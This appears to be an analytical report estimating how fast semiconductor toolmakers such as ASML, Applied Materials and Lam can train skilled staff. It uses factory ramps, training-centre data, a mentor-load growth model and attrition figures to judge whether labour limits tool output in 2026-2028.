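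The 1,000 jobs that Applied Materials has promised at Tampines don't show how fast it is hiring. Siew (2022) already mentioned them in December 2022, in *Applied Materials to open S$600 million factory in Singapore, doubling manufacturing footprint*. In June 2026 the company still expected to add about 1,000 jobs "over the next few years", although by then it must have hired many of the 2,000 workers in Subhani's count. Either these are another 1,000 jobs, or most of the earlier recruits went to other sites and departments. Gan said the new jobs would be in manufacturing, research, headquarters and field services, so here too only some of the recruits have to learn to assemble tools.

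Net growth also understates how many people Applied Materials had to train. Assuming a tenth of the workforce left each year, the company would have lost about 800 people over the two years, when it had an average of 4,000 employees. It would then have needed about 2,800 recruits to grow by 2,000, and about half of the final workforce would have arrived within those two years.

Subhani also reports that Applied Materials has doubled its production capacity in Singapore, while headcount rose by only two-thirds over about the same period. Capacity is what a plant could make with enough people, parts and orders, so these figures don't show whether the recruits quickly became as productive as the existing staff, or more productive with the help of the robots and automatic test systems at Tampines. A company can double capacity by finishing a building, and if the new cleanroom is half full, the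 experienced staff may still be doing most of the work.

Applied Materials' Singapore site has grown much faster than the company as a whole, which added about 2,900 employees, or 8%, in the year to July 2026. If Singapore added 1,000 of them, it accounted for roughly a third of the company's growth. A site with an eighth of the workforce can bring in experienced people from other sites, most obviously Austin, the company's other major manufacturing centre. The company as a whole has no other sites to draw on, so 30% growth in a year at one site isn't evidence that it could grow that fast everywhere.

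### Korea's repair, training and production sites

ASML's campus in Hwaseong, south of Seoul, is a repair and training site, not a factory for new machines, although one headline calls it a "plant". *ASML completes construction of chip equipment plant in Korea* (The Korea Times, 2025) describes a training centre and a repair centre that remanufactures lithography systems. *ASML Completes Hwaseong Campus* (The Asia Business Daily) also mentions offices, and reports that construction ran from November 2022 to November 2025 and cost 240 billion won.

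The campus did not bring a burst of hiring either. The Korea Times reported that about 1,500 people who already worked for ASML in offices around Hwaseong would move there, so their number is not evidence of how quickly ASML trains new staff. The repair centre could still provide some evidence, because rebuilding a used lithography machine takes many of the skills needed to build a new one. ASML would have to publish how many people work there, when they joined and how many machines they restore.

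The training centre on the campus opened in 2026. It has DUV and EUV machines, a cleanroom and the capacity to train 4,000 people a year, Digital Today reported. Not all of this capacity is new, because the centre merged two older ones. One of them opened in Yongin in May 2023, and ASML expected it to increase the company's worldwide EUV training by 30% by 2024, according to The Korea Times' *ASML opens global EUV training center in Korea* (2023).

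If all 4,000 people trained each year were ASML's own engineers, this one centre could train more than two-fifths of the company's roughly 9,500 customer support engineers annually. Most must come for short courses on a particular task or a new model. If the average course lasted two weeks and the centre ran for 50 weeks a year, 160 people would be there at a time. The 4,000 figure measures how many people can attend a course, and a novice who needs 18 months to work independently on an EUV machine will spend most of that time elsewhere.

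Lam builds tools in Korea, but its plant there is not new. Snell ran the plant, in Osan, before he took charge of the Penang project, and by 2020 Archer had described Lam's Korean facility as large. In its June 2026 announcement, Applied Materials listed manufacturing locations in Singapore, the United States, Europe, Israel and Taiwan, but not Korea.

The Korean site most like Batu Kawan is a $100 million innovation and manufacturing centre in Hwaseong, opened by ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools that is easily confused with ASML. The centre adds production capacity. Its opening marked ASM's thirtieth anniversary in Korea, so it too could draw on people who already knew the work. Learning anything about training from this site would require knowing when its recruits started and when they shipped their first tools.

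### What the ramps reveal about learning

That leaves two factories to compare, Lam's and Applied Materials'. They took about the same time to build, but Lam held its opening ceremony within months of starting operations, while Applied Materials held its ceremony about two years after starting.

| Milestone | Batu Kawan (Lam) | Tampines (Applied Materials) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of construction | May 2020 | December 2022 |
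| Start of operations | May 2021 | First half of 2024 |
| Official opening | August 2021 | June 2026 |
| First shipment | By mid-September 2021 (modules) | No public date |
| Volume production | No public date | By June 2026 |
| Company's nearest older factory | Outside Southeast Asia | In Singapore |

Batu Kawan gives the tighter limit on training time. Anyone who joined Lam there and helped build the first modules learned enough to do so within about 13 months. Many must have had much less time. If Lam hired at a steady pace, half of the 450 people working there at the opening had joined less than six months earlier.

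This limit applies to learning to help build a module, which is a much smaller task than learning to build a whole tool. A Lam tool typically has several chambers that process wafers and a unit that moves the wafers between them, and someone still has to make these parts work together. A new plant can also divide module assembly into narrow jobs, so that each recruit learns a few steps and someone else checks the result.

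Even the 13-month limit depends on who did the work. Snell had managed two of Lam's older plants, and Batu Kawan's general manager, Soon Kuek, had held engineering and supply chain posts at Lam and spent over 20 years in the United States. Experienced assemblers may have come to Penang too, though the pandemic made travel difficult. Ten of them could have built the first few modules while the recruits fetched parts and watched, in which case the first shipment wouldn't show how fast the recruits learned. This explanation is less plausible as production grows, because visiting experts can't staff a large plant for long.

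Lam's recruits had also learned some of what they needed before they were hired, as had ASML's recruits from the US military. Goh said Lam picked Penang because its workforce had experience in aerospace, health products manufacturing and other high-tech fields. A plant in a region without such industries would probably increase output more slowly, even with the same training. Penang could also run short of skilled people. Kuek was pleased with her recruits in 2020 but expected demand to exceed supply at some point.

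Headcount growth doesn't narrow the limit. If two plants each started with eight people and hired 37 a month, as Lam did, both would have about 450 employees after a year. If recruits took three months to learn the job at the first plant and nine at the second, about 340 people could do their job at the first and only about 120 at the second. Both plants could still announce the same number of jobs and ship a first module, which takes only one competent crew.

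The difference would show up later, in output. If both plants stopped hiring at the end of that year, the first would reach full production three months later and the second nine months later. The delay between the last large group of recruits and peak output is therefore a much better measure of training time than the date of the first shipment. Calculating it would require monthly output and headcount for each plant, which neither company publishes.

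Lam's record contains a hint of such a delay. It planned to have about 600 employees by the end of 2021, and in 2022 Archer still described the ramp as incomplete. One possible explanation is that some of those employees were still learning. But Lam was also bringing its suppliers to Malaysia, and it may have needed more equipment or people than planned.

The Singapore site gives a weaker limit on how long training takes. Applied Materials had up to 29 months from the start of operations to reach volume production, and it could move experienced people over from its older factory instead of relying entirely on beginners. The public timeline might look the same even if assemblers there took two years to learn their job.

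The two ramps are compatible with the earlier estimate that a new assembler contributes a useful amount within about three months, but they don't confirm it, since six or nine months would also fit. Batu Kawan makes it unlikely that factory recruits need two years before they can do any useful work on a tool, even though Applied Materials' apprenticeship in California lasts that long. The ramps don't show how long field service, process and design engineers take to train, because a factory can ship modules without training any of them.

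Lam's second Malaysian factory may provide a better test. In April 2026 Lam expected it to start in the second half of the year, according to MarketBeat (2026). Lam now has people in Malaysia who have been building its modules for up to five years and can teach the recruits. If the second factory gets from its first recruits to steady output much faster than Batu Kawan did, a shortage of local teachers would be one likely reason for Batu Kawan's slower ramp.

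## How fast can a skilled workforce grow if its own members do the teaching?

Skilled engineers do most of the teaching at a toolmaker, so the number of people it can train depends on how many skilled engineers it already has. The workforce can therefore grow by a percentage of its current size each year. That percentage depends on how long training takes, how many learners each skilled worker can take on, and what share of skilled workers leave. Classrooms matter too, but toolmakers can add those fairly quickly.

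### What the training centres can hold

ASML said that when it opened its EUV training centre in Tainan in 2020, it had 14 trainers there and expected to train 360 engineers a year, some of them for customers. That is about 26 engineers per trainer a year. The centre cost 13.5 million euros over two years (Taipei Times, 2020), or about $16 million at the time. That is 4% of the price of one of ASML's most advanced EUV machines, which cost roughly $400 million each.

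The Phoenix academy is larger. ASML designed it to train more than 1,000 engineers a year and eventually expects it to train 2,000, and the building can run day and night, Cherney reported. Classes began in 2024, more than a year before the academy officially opened, and it brought ASML's total to nine training centres worldwide, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *ASML Unveils Technical Academy In Phoenix* (2025).

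Adding up these numbers doesn't give ASML's yearly supply of new engineers, because Phoenix also teaches customers' staff and existing employees who need new skills. An experienced engineer who comes back for a course on a new model probably counts as a trainee again.

At its press conference on the 2025 results, ASML said that its academy in Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, trains about 400 employees on an average day and about 26,500 people a year. If the academy opens 250 days a year, the average visit lasts just under four days. The yearly total equals 60% of ASML's workforce, which means many people must come more than once.

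The Korean centre trains about 4,000 people a year with 25 instructors, Digital Today reported. That is about 160 trainees per instructor, six times as many as in Tainan, probably because Tainan's figure covers people who complete a long curriculum, while Korea's covers people who attend any of its more than 130 courses. If a trainer teaches six people at a time for 40 weeks a year, each trainee gets about nine weeks of teaching in Tainan and a week and a half in Korea. Even nine weeks is only about an eighth of the 18 months an EUV novice needs.

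ASML probably has enough classroom places to support fast growth. Its Eindhoven training centre, one of nine, has 400 places a day. If ASML reserved them all for novices and gave each novice 12 weeks of courses, about as long as the product courses at Applied Materials and KLA, the centre could teach roughly 1,700 people a year, equal to 18% of ASML's approximately 9,500 customer support engineers. Factory staff and experienced engineers need many of those places, but ASML could build more.

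ASML can also find classroom trainers without taking its best engineers out of the field. In a job advertisement for a trainer in Tainan, it accepts candidates with less than a year of experience and does not require knowledge of its own systems, though that is an advantage. It strongly prefers a background in field service or similar work. New trainers presumably learn the course before they teach it.

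Applied Materials expects most learning to happen on the job, where teaching is harder to expand. When a beginner replaces a part on a customer's machine, someone experienced in the work has to watch, and a trainer who finished the course last month doesn't have that experience.

### A simple growth model

Suppose a toolmaker has 100 skilled engineers who can teach 20 learners at a time, and training takes half a year. They can train two groups a year, adding 40 engineers. If five skilled engineers leave during the year, the skilled workforce grows by 35, or 35%.

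The general version uses four quantities. S is the number of skilled people and k is the mentor load, so kS people are learning at any time. If training takes T years, about kS/T of them qualify each year. If a share a of the skilled staff leaves each year, the workforce loses aS. Subtracting the losses and dividing by S gives the growth rate:

g = k/T − a

The table below uses two illustrative assumptions: k is 0.2, or one learner for every five skilled people, and a is 5%. The three training times are ASML's 18 months to independent work on EUV machines, Applied Materials' 190 days to proficiency, and Applied Materials' three months to a first certificate.

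| Training time | Growth rate, simple formula | Doubling time | Growth rate if everyone trains for exactly T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 8% | About 8 years | 8% |
| 190 days | 33% | About 2 years | 30% |
| 3 months | 75% | About 1 year | 68% |

In the model, people start teaching as soon as they qualify. Growth therefore compounds within the year, and a rate of 75% doubles the workforce in slightly less than a year. If the 190 days in the middle row are working days, that row's growth rate falls from 33% to 22%.

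The last column corrects an error in the simple formula, which assumes that learners are spread evenly over the training period. In a growing workforce, each intake is larger than the one before, so more learners are near the start of training than near the end.

To correct for this, let N be the number of people who start training per year at today's pace. If the intake grows at the rate g, the people who qualify today come from an intake that was smaller by a factor of e^(−gT). They qualify at a rate of Ne^(−gT) a year, which has to cover both growth and departures, (g + a)S. The people now in training are all those who started within the last T years. Adding up those intakes gives N(1 − e^(−gT))/g, which has to equal kS. Dividing the first equation by the second removes N and S:

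g + a = kg/(e^(gT) − 1)

The equation has g on both sides, so it has to be solved by trial and error or by computer. The correction is small when the workforce grows little during one training period, and here it never changes the results much.

The mentor load, or the number of learners per trained engineer, matters far more, and no toolmaker seems to publish it. With 18 months of training, a load of 0.2 gives 8% annual growth, while 0.1 gives under 2% and 0.4 gives 22%. A team of 100 EUV engineers must always have seven or eight learners just to replace the 5% who leave each year.

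A toolmaker can choose a higher mentor load, but this immediately leaves less skilled labour for other work. If each learner takes up a quarter of a skilled engineer's time, a load of 0.2 uses 5% of the skilled labour and a load of 0.4 uses 10%. If training takes 18 months, the company waits that long for the first new engineers. A service manager already short of people for the night shift will find that hard to accept, even if it would solve the shortage later.

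### Attrition in the companies' reports

The assumed attrition of 5% is close to what ASML and Applied Materials report. ASML says 1,847 employees, or 4.2%, left in 2025, including people who retired or lost their jobs. By a slightly different measure, reported in ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation*, attrition rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 4.1% in 2025. The company wants to keep that rate below 7%.

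Applied Materials' voluntary turnover ranged from 4.3% in 2024 to 8.5% in 2022 over the six fiscal years reported in its *2024 Impact Report*. These rates exclude dismissals, so total losses must have been higher. Other employers in the industry may lose more, since Training magazine puts average retention at about 90% in fiscal 2023, which implies attrition of about 10%.

Attrition matters most when training is slow. If training takes 18 months, raising attrition from 5% to 8.5% cuts the growth rate from 8% to 5% and lengthens the doubling time from 8 years to 14. If training takes 190 days, the same rise only cuts growth from 33% to 30%.

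Applied Materials' attrition was highest in fiscal 2022, when it most needed to keep people. Its regular full-time workforce grew by 22% that year, from 27,223 to 33,306. Skilled people probably get more job offers from other companies during a hiring boom, so a toolmaker that plans with the attrition of a quiet year will overestimate how fast it can grow.

These are company-wide averages, and neither company breaks them down by job. A team's rate must also count people who change roles within the company. ASML's installation engineers, for example, can expect to move to another role after three years. If they spend one of those years being trained, the team needs one learner for every two skilled installers to stay the same size.

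Fiscal 2022 at Applied Materials is also the best available check on the model, because it covers a whole company that couldn't borrow experienced people from another site. The company needed about 8,700 recruits to add about 6,100 employees and replace the roughly 2,600 who left voluntarily. Continuing at that pace would have required about 15 learners for every 100 skilled people if training took 190 days, and about 43 if it took 18 months. The lower ratio seems manageable, but the higher one would have strained any service team.

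But this was one year's growth, not a steady rate. Headcount includes recruits who are still learning the job, and many recruits must also have taken office jobs that didn't require them to learn to repair or build a tool. The 22% therefore measures how fast Applied Materials could hire, and its skilled workforce may have grown more slowly.

The company's training hours suggest that most learning happens outside courses. Regular employees averaged 57 hours of recorded training in fiscal 2022, compared with 58 the year before, although far more of them were new. Even if all of the roughly 1.9 million hours had gone to the 8,700 recruits, each would have received only about 215 hours, or a little over five working weeks.

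### How growth dilutes experience

A workforce that grows quickly is full of people who have just arrived. If growth and attrition are steady, and newcomers leave as often as veterans, the share of staff who have been there for less than t years is:

1 − e^(−(g + a)t)

In a workforce that grows 30% a year with 5% annual attrition, 41% of the staff have less than 18 months' tenure. With no growth and the same attrition, only 7% do. Median tenure is less than two years in the growing workforce and about 14 years in the static one.

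ASML and Applied Materials don't seem to publish how long their employees have worked there, but their hiring gives a rough idea. ASML's headcount rose from 43,395 to 44,175 in 2025 even though 1,847 people left, so it hired about 2,600. That means at most 6% of its employees at the end of the year had been there for less than a year. At Applied Materials, the share was about a quarter at the end of fiscal 2022.

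ASML publishes the ages of its employees. The number under 30 fell from 8,130 to 6,998 in 2025, even though the workforce grew slightly. Some of them turned 30, and ASML hired too few young people to replace them. We would expect this after a slow year of hiring, but age is a poor substitute for tenure because a new hire can be 45.

A slow year leaves a toolmaker with many experienced people and few beginners to teach. If ASML wanted to expand customer support, it could probably take on many learners straight away, but the first novices on EUV machines would still need 18 months of training.

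Dilution does the most harm where the work depends on having seen a problem before. Suppose an engineer meets a particular fault about once in five years. In the static workforce, 78% of staff have been there long enough to expect to have seen it, compared with 17% at 30% growth. Second-line support can partly make up for this, but its experts come from the same workforce and take years to replace.

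Dilution also slows down the teaching. The model lets people teach on the day they qualify, which is hardest to believe when training takes three months. Suppose that a toolmaker allowed people to teach only after three years as a skilled worker, similar to the rule for mentors in Applied Materials' Californian apprenticeship. The share of skilled staff who could teach would then be e^(−3(g + a)), and the growth rate would follow from:

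g + a = (k/T)e^(−3(g + a))

With the same assumptions as before, the growth rates fall to 5% for 18 months of training, 16% for 190 days and 26% for three months. Shortening the training from 190 days to three months would raise the growth rate by about 60%, instead of more than doubling it, because the workforce would run short of people with enough experience to teach.

Requiring three years of experience before someone can teach is too strict for much of the work. A colleague who learned a step recently may well be able to teach it. If only veterans were allowed to teach, each could also take on more learners. For diagnosing faults on a stopped machine, though, three years is probably not too long.

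### What the model leaves out

A toolmaker can also hire people who already know the work. If training takes 18 months and the skilled workforce is growing 8% a year, hiring experienced recruits equal to 3% of that workforce each year raises growth to 11%. But an engineer who moves from Lam to Applied Materials adds to Applied's growth while increasing Lam's attrition, so the industry gains only when recruits come from outside it. Those recruits may still need training. ASML's hires from the US military, for example, have to learn lithography, so they reduce the average training time but don't skip training altogether.

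Learners also need tools to practise on. Applied Materials told Training magazine that a piece of equipment costs between $3.5 million and $15 million to acquire and maintain, and that the company has to run many types and models. KLA has put more tools into its classrooms as demand for training and certifying its service staff has doubled. ASML's trainers in Tainan sometimes teach an evening shift from 4 p.m. to 1 a.m., presumably so that more people can use the same machine modules. There may be almost none of the newest tools to practise on outside the factory, which is probably why ASML was still training High-NA engineers in the Netherlands when the Phoenix academy opened. Digital Today reported that ASML plans to add High-NA courses in Korea.

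If practice tools are the limit, the workforce no longer grows by a constant percentage. Suppose a company can train only 360 engineers a year, the number planned for Tainan, and loses 5% of its engineers a year. It grows by 31% in a year if it has 1,000 engineers, but by only about 2% if it has 5,000. At 7,200 it stops growing, because the 360 people it trains each year only replace those who leave. To keep growing at the same rate, a toolmaker has to add practice tools as fast as it adds people. That should be possible with old models but harder with the newest ones, because waiting customers will want every machine the factory can build.

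Mentors differ in how well they teach, but the model uses only an average. If half of the mentors need 12 months to make an engineer independent and the other half need 24, the average is 18 months. But a training place with a faster mentor produces twice as many engineers as one with a slower mentor, so the workforce grows by 10% a year instead of the 8% implied by the average. Giving all the learners to the faster half would raise growth to 15%, provided those mentors could handle twice as many learners without teaching them worse. To do this, a company has to know who its good mentors are. Applied Materials' factory software tracks the performance of trainers as well as learners, and ASML has a dashboard for time-to-competence in its factories, so both companies may have the data to identify them.

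Learners also do useful work before they finish training. If they do half as much as a skilled engineer on average, a mentor load of 0.2 adds about 10% to the available labour, minus the time mentors spend teaching. This doesn't raise the long-run growth rate, because the number of learners grows in line with the skilled workforce and the addition stays at about 10%.

Recent recruits could raise the growth rate indirectly by freeing other people to teach. An engineer who has been at ASML for six months can probably replace worn parts on schedule, which gives a more experienced colleague time to show someone else how to diagnose a fault. The same engineer can teach that simple maintenance to the next recruit. Each person then learns from someone slightly further ahead, and only the last stage of training needs an expert. Each mentor could take on many more trainees for simple tasks than for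 difficult ones. The number of people who can do scheduled maintenance could grow by tens of per cent a year, while the number who can repair any EUV machine unaided would grow much more slowly.

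## Is trained labour what limits tool output today?

Trained labour probably isn't the main limit on tool output in late 2026. Toolmakers say they could sell more if their customers had more cleanroom space, and they have begun to run short of parts. But much of this year's growth came from people they had trained earlier, and their plans for the next two years require growth of about 30% a year. In the growth model, a field service workforce with 190 days of training can grow at roughly that rate at most. An EUV team whose novices need 18 months can grow at just over a quarter of that rate.

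### Expansion plans for 2027 and 2028

ASML expects to ship about 65 standard (low-NA) EUV machines in 2026. In July, ASML (2026) told investors that it planned to raise its capacity for these machines by about 30% in 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, numbers that ASML's managers discussed with analysts (Benzinga, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). ASML has the same percentage increases in mind for immersion machines, its most advanced DUV type, of which it will ship about 130 in 2026.

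These plans keep rising. In April, ASML (2026) was aiming for at least 60 low-NA machines in 2026 and 80 in 2027. That month its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told shareholders that ASML would avoid becoming the chip industry's bottleneck, according to KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). By October, Fouquet no longer expected to fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. ASML was looking for ways to add more than 30% in 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

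ASML began building a second campus in Eindhoven on 8 September (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026). Its much smaller campus in Korea took three years to build, so the new one may not add much output before 2029.

Applied Materials wants the capacity to double its quarterly output of systems by 2028, finance chief Brice Hill said on the company's *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Counting from July 2026, output would have to grow about 63% a year to double by the start of 2028, or 33% a year to double by the end. The target is for capacity, so actual output could be lower.

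Lam has not announced a comparable target. In Lam Research's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Tim Archer forecasts that Lam's revenue from new systems will grow by well over 40% in 2026, and Lam expects to grow faster than the chipmaking tool market for the third year in a row. Archer also expects chipmakers worldwide to spend more than $200 billion on tools in 2027, up about 30% from about $155 billion in 2026.

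### Sales have grown much faster than headcount

| Company | Revenue growth | Headcount growth | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 35% to 38% | About 1% | Sales: 2026 forecast against 2025. Headcount: end of 2025 to September 2026 |
| Applied Materials | 25% | 8% | Quarter to July 2026 against a year earlier |
| Lam | 54% | 25% | Quarter to September 2026 against a year earlier |

ASML's numbers look like strong evidence that a toolmaker can expand without training many people. ASML had sales of €32.7 billion in 2025 and expects €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026. Its workforce grew only from 44,175 to just over 44,500, so sales per employee would rise from about €740,000 to about €1 million.

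But the flat headcount understates hiring elsewhere in the company, because ASML was also cutting about 1,700 positions, mostly leadership roles in technology and IT. In the second quarter it booked costs for a "Technology and IT transformation", mostly under research and development, and these were presumably for the cuts. If all 1,700 people had left by September, the rest of the company must have grown by about 2,000 people, or 5%. If few had left, it grew by little more than 1%.

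A toolmaker can also increase sales without extra work by charging more. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, told analysts that strong demand gives the company more flexibility on pricing, although long order lead times delay the effect, Benzinga reported. Applied Materials adopted what it calls value-based pricing three years ago and now earns higher margins on new and existing products.

Comparing costs instead of sales roughly removes the effect of prices, because charging more for the same machine raises sales but not the cost of making it. ASML's gross margin, the share of sales left after that cost, was 52.8% in 2025, and the company expects about 56% in 2026. At those margins, the cost would rise 27%, from about €15.4 billion to €19.6 billion, while sales rise by about 36%. Higher prices and more profitable products seem to explain about a quarter of the sales growth.

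The result is similar for Applied Materials. Its systems revenue rose 27% in the year to July, and its margin on systems rose from 53.5% to 55.4%, which implies that systems costs rose about 22%.

This method has its own errors. Suppliers may have raised their prices, and a new model with costlier optics may take no longer to assemble. But the number of EUV machines has also grown. ASML (2026) sold 48 of all types in 2025, so 65 low-NA machines this year is an increase of at least 35%. Immersion output is flat. Price alone therefore can't explain why ASML has grown so much with so few new people.

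ASML can also give its customers more capacity by making each machine more productive. In 2027, 30% more low-NA machines should provide about 45% more wafer capacity because ASML will ship newer, faster models. Each machine will process about 12% more wafers on average, so the same capacity will take less labour to build and install. ASML also sells upgrades that make machines already in fabs more productive, though someone still has to install many of them.

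### Doubling revenue without doubling staff

Gary Dickerson, Applied Materials' chief executive, told Bloomberg in an interview that he expects to double revenue without doubling staff. In his prepared remarks for the August earnings call, he said AI was helping operations, supply chain and corporate functions to scale revenue "significantly faster than our headcount", but did not give a ratio or a date.

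The forecast is easy to meet, since a company that doubled its revenue with 90% more staff would satisfy it. If Applied Materials kept to last year's pattern, it would double its revenue in about three years and still add about 10,500 employees, an increase of 27%.

Those savings are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Hill said general and administrative costs had fallen to their lowest share of operating expenses in the company's history. An accounts department can handle bigger invoices with the same people, but every additional tool adds maintenance work for service staff. In the quarter to July, Applied Materials added more than 1,500 people in manufacturing and customer support, including over 1,000 customer support engineers. The company had just over 9,000 service engineers around fiscal 2024, so it enlarged that group by about a tenth.

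If Applied Materials kept hiring at this rate for another quarter and each recruit took 190 days to become proficient, it would have about 2,000 learners at once. That is more than one for every five of those 9,000 engineers, roughly the mentor load assumed in the growth model. The company may have more engineers to teach them by now, which would lighten the load.

Later results show that quarterly revenue can mislead. In the quarter to October, Applied Materials' revenue grew 53% from a year earlier to $10.41 billion, and the company forecast about $11.1 billion for the next quarter, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026). The forecast is about 7% higher in total but slightly lower per week, because the next quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13.

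### Trained people with time to spare

Much of ASML's growth in 2026 probably came from staff who weren't fully busy before. Toolmakers hired heavily during the chip boom of 2021 to 2023, when Applied Materials' workforce grew 22% in one fiscal year. Demand then became uneven. ASML's revenue from DUV machines fell 6% in 2025, and the company worked with suppliers this year to "reaccelerate" its output of immersion machines. People hired in 2022 have had plenty of time to learn the job, even if that took 18 months.

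ASML's expected sales growth within the year also suggests that its staff had spare capacity. It sold €8.8 billion in the first quarter and expects to sell €14.2 billion to €15.2 billion in the fourth, with nearly the same number of employees. The midpoint of that range is 67% above first-quarter sales. Some of the machines sold in the fourth quarter will have been under construction for months, and the timing of sales depends on when customers accept deliveries. Even so, ASML could hardly increase its sales this much if everyone had been fully occupied in January.

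A full year at the fourth-quarter pace would bring in almost €59 billion, about 32% more than the 2026 forecast. If ASML can keep up that pace, it may already have most of the trained people it needs for its 2027 plan, but it would need many more for 2028.

A company's spare engineers can absorb growth only once, and while there are some left, there seems to be little reason to hire. Suppose a toolmaker has 100 trained engineers but only enough work for 75, and the work grows by 30% a year. After one year there is work for about 98, so the company still has enough engineers. After two years there is work for about 127. If training takes 18 months, the 27 additional engineers must start six months into the first year, when about 14 of the original 100 still have no work and few managers would find it easy to get approval to hire.

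Lam seems to have passed this point already. In the quarter to September 2025, it added about 400 people and reached 19,400, according to Lam Research's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). In the same quarter of 2026, it added about 1,900, mainly in its factories and field teams, and reached 24,300. At that quarterly rate, its workforce would grow by about 38% in a year. Lam's revenue still grew faster than its headcount, but the company could not have supplied this year's tools with last year's staff.

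### What the companies name as limits

Toolmakers mention customers' cleanrooms more than any other limit. A chipmaker can't use a tool without a clean, powered place to put it, so a late building delays the order. Doug Bettinger, Lam's finance chief, called 2026 "primarily cleanroom constrained". ASML had said in January that its growth this year would depend on whether customers' fabs were ready.

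Cleanroom space turned out to be a flexible limit. In January, Lam Research (2026) expected chipmakers to spend about $135 billion on tools in 2026 and said a shortage of cleanroom space was holding spending back. By October it expected about $155 billion, 15% more. Bettinger explained that customers had used their existing space more fully and brought projects forward. Lam expects ten large new fabs to open during 2027, which should ease the shortage but will also require installers in many places at once.

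Suppliers' parts come next, and this shortage is getting worse. Lam Research said its revenue forecast for the December quarter, $8.6 billion, would have been a bit higher without supply problems. An analyst suggested the problems had lowered the forecast by $300 million to $400 million, about 4%, but Bettinger would not confirm a number. Archer said demand for some suppliers' parts is growing much faster than Lam itself, because products such as those for advanced packaging are growing fastest. He expects suppliers to catch up soon.

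The critical supplier for EUV machines is the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors and other optics. Li (2026), in *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck*, names those optics as a limit on ASML's output. Their supply also limits which models ASML can sell. Dassen said ASML would almost certainly stop selling an older EUV model after this year because Zeiss's optics for it were running out.

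Bettinger listed hiring and training third among the things the industry needs for next year's growth, after parts and cleanrooms, and added that the industry is good at all of this. Applied Materials says that doubling its output depends on hiring and training, but this does not necessarily mean that labour is what limits its output. ASML credited its installation teams, along with its factories and suppliers, with making this year's higher output possible.

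Toolmakers' own factory space is the least pressing limit for now. Fouquet told analysts that ASML could achieve both 30% increases in its existing buildings by using its cleanrooms better. Applied Materials has nearly doubled its manufacturing space over the past several years. Space could matter more for ASML if it tries to make more than 110 low-NA machines in 2028, before the new campus is ready.

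Lack of money is not limiting tool output. ASML's net profit rose to €5 billion in the third quarter, from €2.1 billion a year earlier (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*).

This ranking relies on what executives tell investors, and they have a reason to prefer some explanations. Lam isn't to blame when a customer lacks a cleanroom, but a shortage of trained installers would raise questions about why Lam hadn't hired sooner. Lam's accounts provide a weak check. If installers were falling far behind, deferred revenue, which is money billed or received for unfinished work, would probably pile up. Lam's deferred revenue rose by about 9% in the September quarter, while revenue rose by 22%. But deferred revenue also depends on customers' down payments, which fell that quarter and could have hidden a modest delay in installation.

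A shortage of parts or cleanroom space can result from a shortage of skilled labour at another company. Suppliers need skilled workers to polish the mirrors for EUV machines, and builders need them to weld the gas pipes in new fabs. If a toolmaker's supplier or its customer's builder couldn't train people fast enough, the toolmaker would report the problem as "supply chain" or "cleanroom availability".

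### The dispute over installers in Arizona

The best-known fab delay blamed on a shortage of skilled labour was in Phoenix, Arizona. In July 2023 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC postponed production at its first fab there from 2024 to 2025. Its chairman, Mark Liu, told investors that there were not enough workers with the specialised skills to install equipment in a semiconductor plant. TSMC planned to send experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers.

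Local unions rejected this explanation. Aaron Butler, president of the Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council, accused TSMC of blaming American workers for its own failures and complained of poor management and safety problems at the site. A pipefitters' union, Arizona Pipe Trades 469, petitioned politicians to refuse visas for about 500 Taiwanese workers, arguing that TSMC was using a supposed shortage to bring in cheaper labour.

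TSMC had a late project to explain and wanted the visas, while the unions wanted the jobs. Arizona had workers with relevant skills, because Intel had built fabs in nearby Chandler for decades. But Intel was building two more at the time, so many of those workers may have been busy, and their experience with Intel's fabs wouldn't have taught them TSMC's design and procedures.

The numbers also don't show whether the project needed the 500 specialists. TSMC said about 12,000 people were working on the site each day, so the specialists would have added only about 4%. A shortage of even a small group can delay a whole project if everyone else has to wait for their work, but these 500 could equally have been convenient rather than necessary.

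In December 2023 TSMC and the trades council reached an agreement covering training, safety and the use of foreign specialists. TSMC started volume production in the last quarter of 2024, ahead of the revised schedule. Within about 18 months, TSMC and its contractors had found or taught enough of whatever skills were missing in the summer of 2023.

The dispute is weak evidence about toolmakers' own staff because it mainly concerned construction trades, such as pipefitters and electricians, who prepare a fab and connect its equipment. Neither TSMC nor the unions publicly blamed the toolmakers' installation engineers. The dispute does show that a toolmaker whose machine and crew are ready can still have to wait for other employers' skilled workers.

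### Roles that could run short at 30% a year

Output that grows by 30% a year more than doubles in three years. The effect on each role's workload depends on whether it scales with the number of tools shipped each year or the total number in use.

Installation work follows shipments, so EUV installers are the most likely to run short first. Many leave the role after three years, so a team of 100 trained installers needs 50 new ones a year to stay the same size. If the team were growing steadily by 30% a year, about 43 would leave, because the older intakes were smaller. It would then need to train about 73 people a year, 43 to replace those leaving and 30 to grow.

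If ASML persuaded installers to stay for four years after training, that number would fall to about 46. More deliveries also give learners more installations to practise on, which partly eases the shortage that slowed their training before. But if ten large fabs open in one year, the same experts may have to do the difficult installations and teach at the same time.

Work for EUV service engineers grows more slowly than shipments, because it depends on the number of machines in use. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 EUV machines were running at the end of 2025. Adding 65, 85 and 110 machines over the next three years would increase the total by 22% to 24% a year, while shipments would grow by about 30% a year. Under the growth model, with 18 months of training and 5% attrition, a team would need about two learners for every five skilled engineers to keep up. With half as many learners,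 it would fall behind within a year or two, unless the machines began to need less service.

ASML should have enough service engineers for its older machines. It sold 86 new lithography machines of all types in the second quarter and 113 in the third, a pace of about 400 a year. That adds 8% a year to the more than 5,000 machines its engineers look after, before subtracting any that customers retire. Some DUV engineers could retrain for EUV and would probably learn faster than novices.

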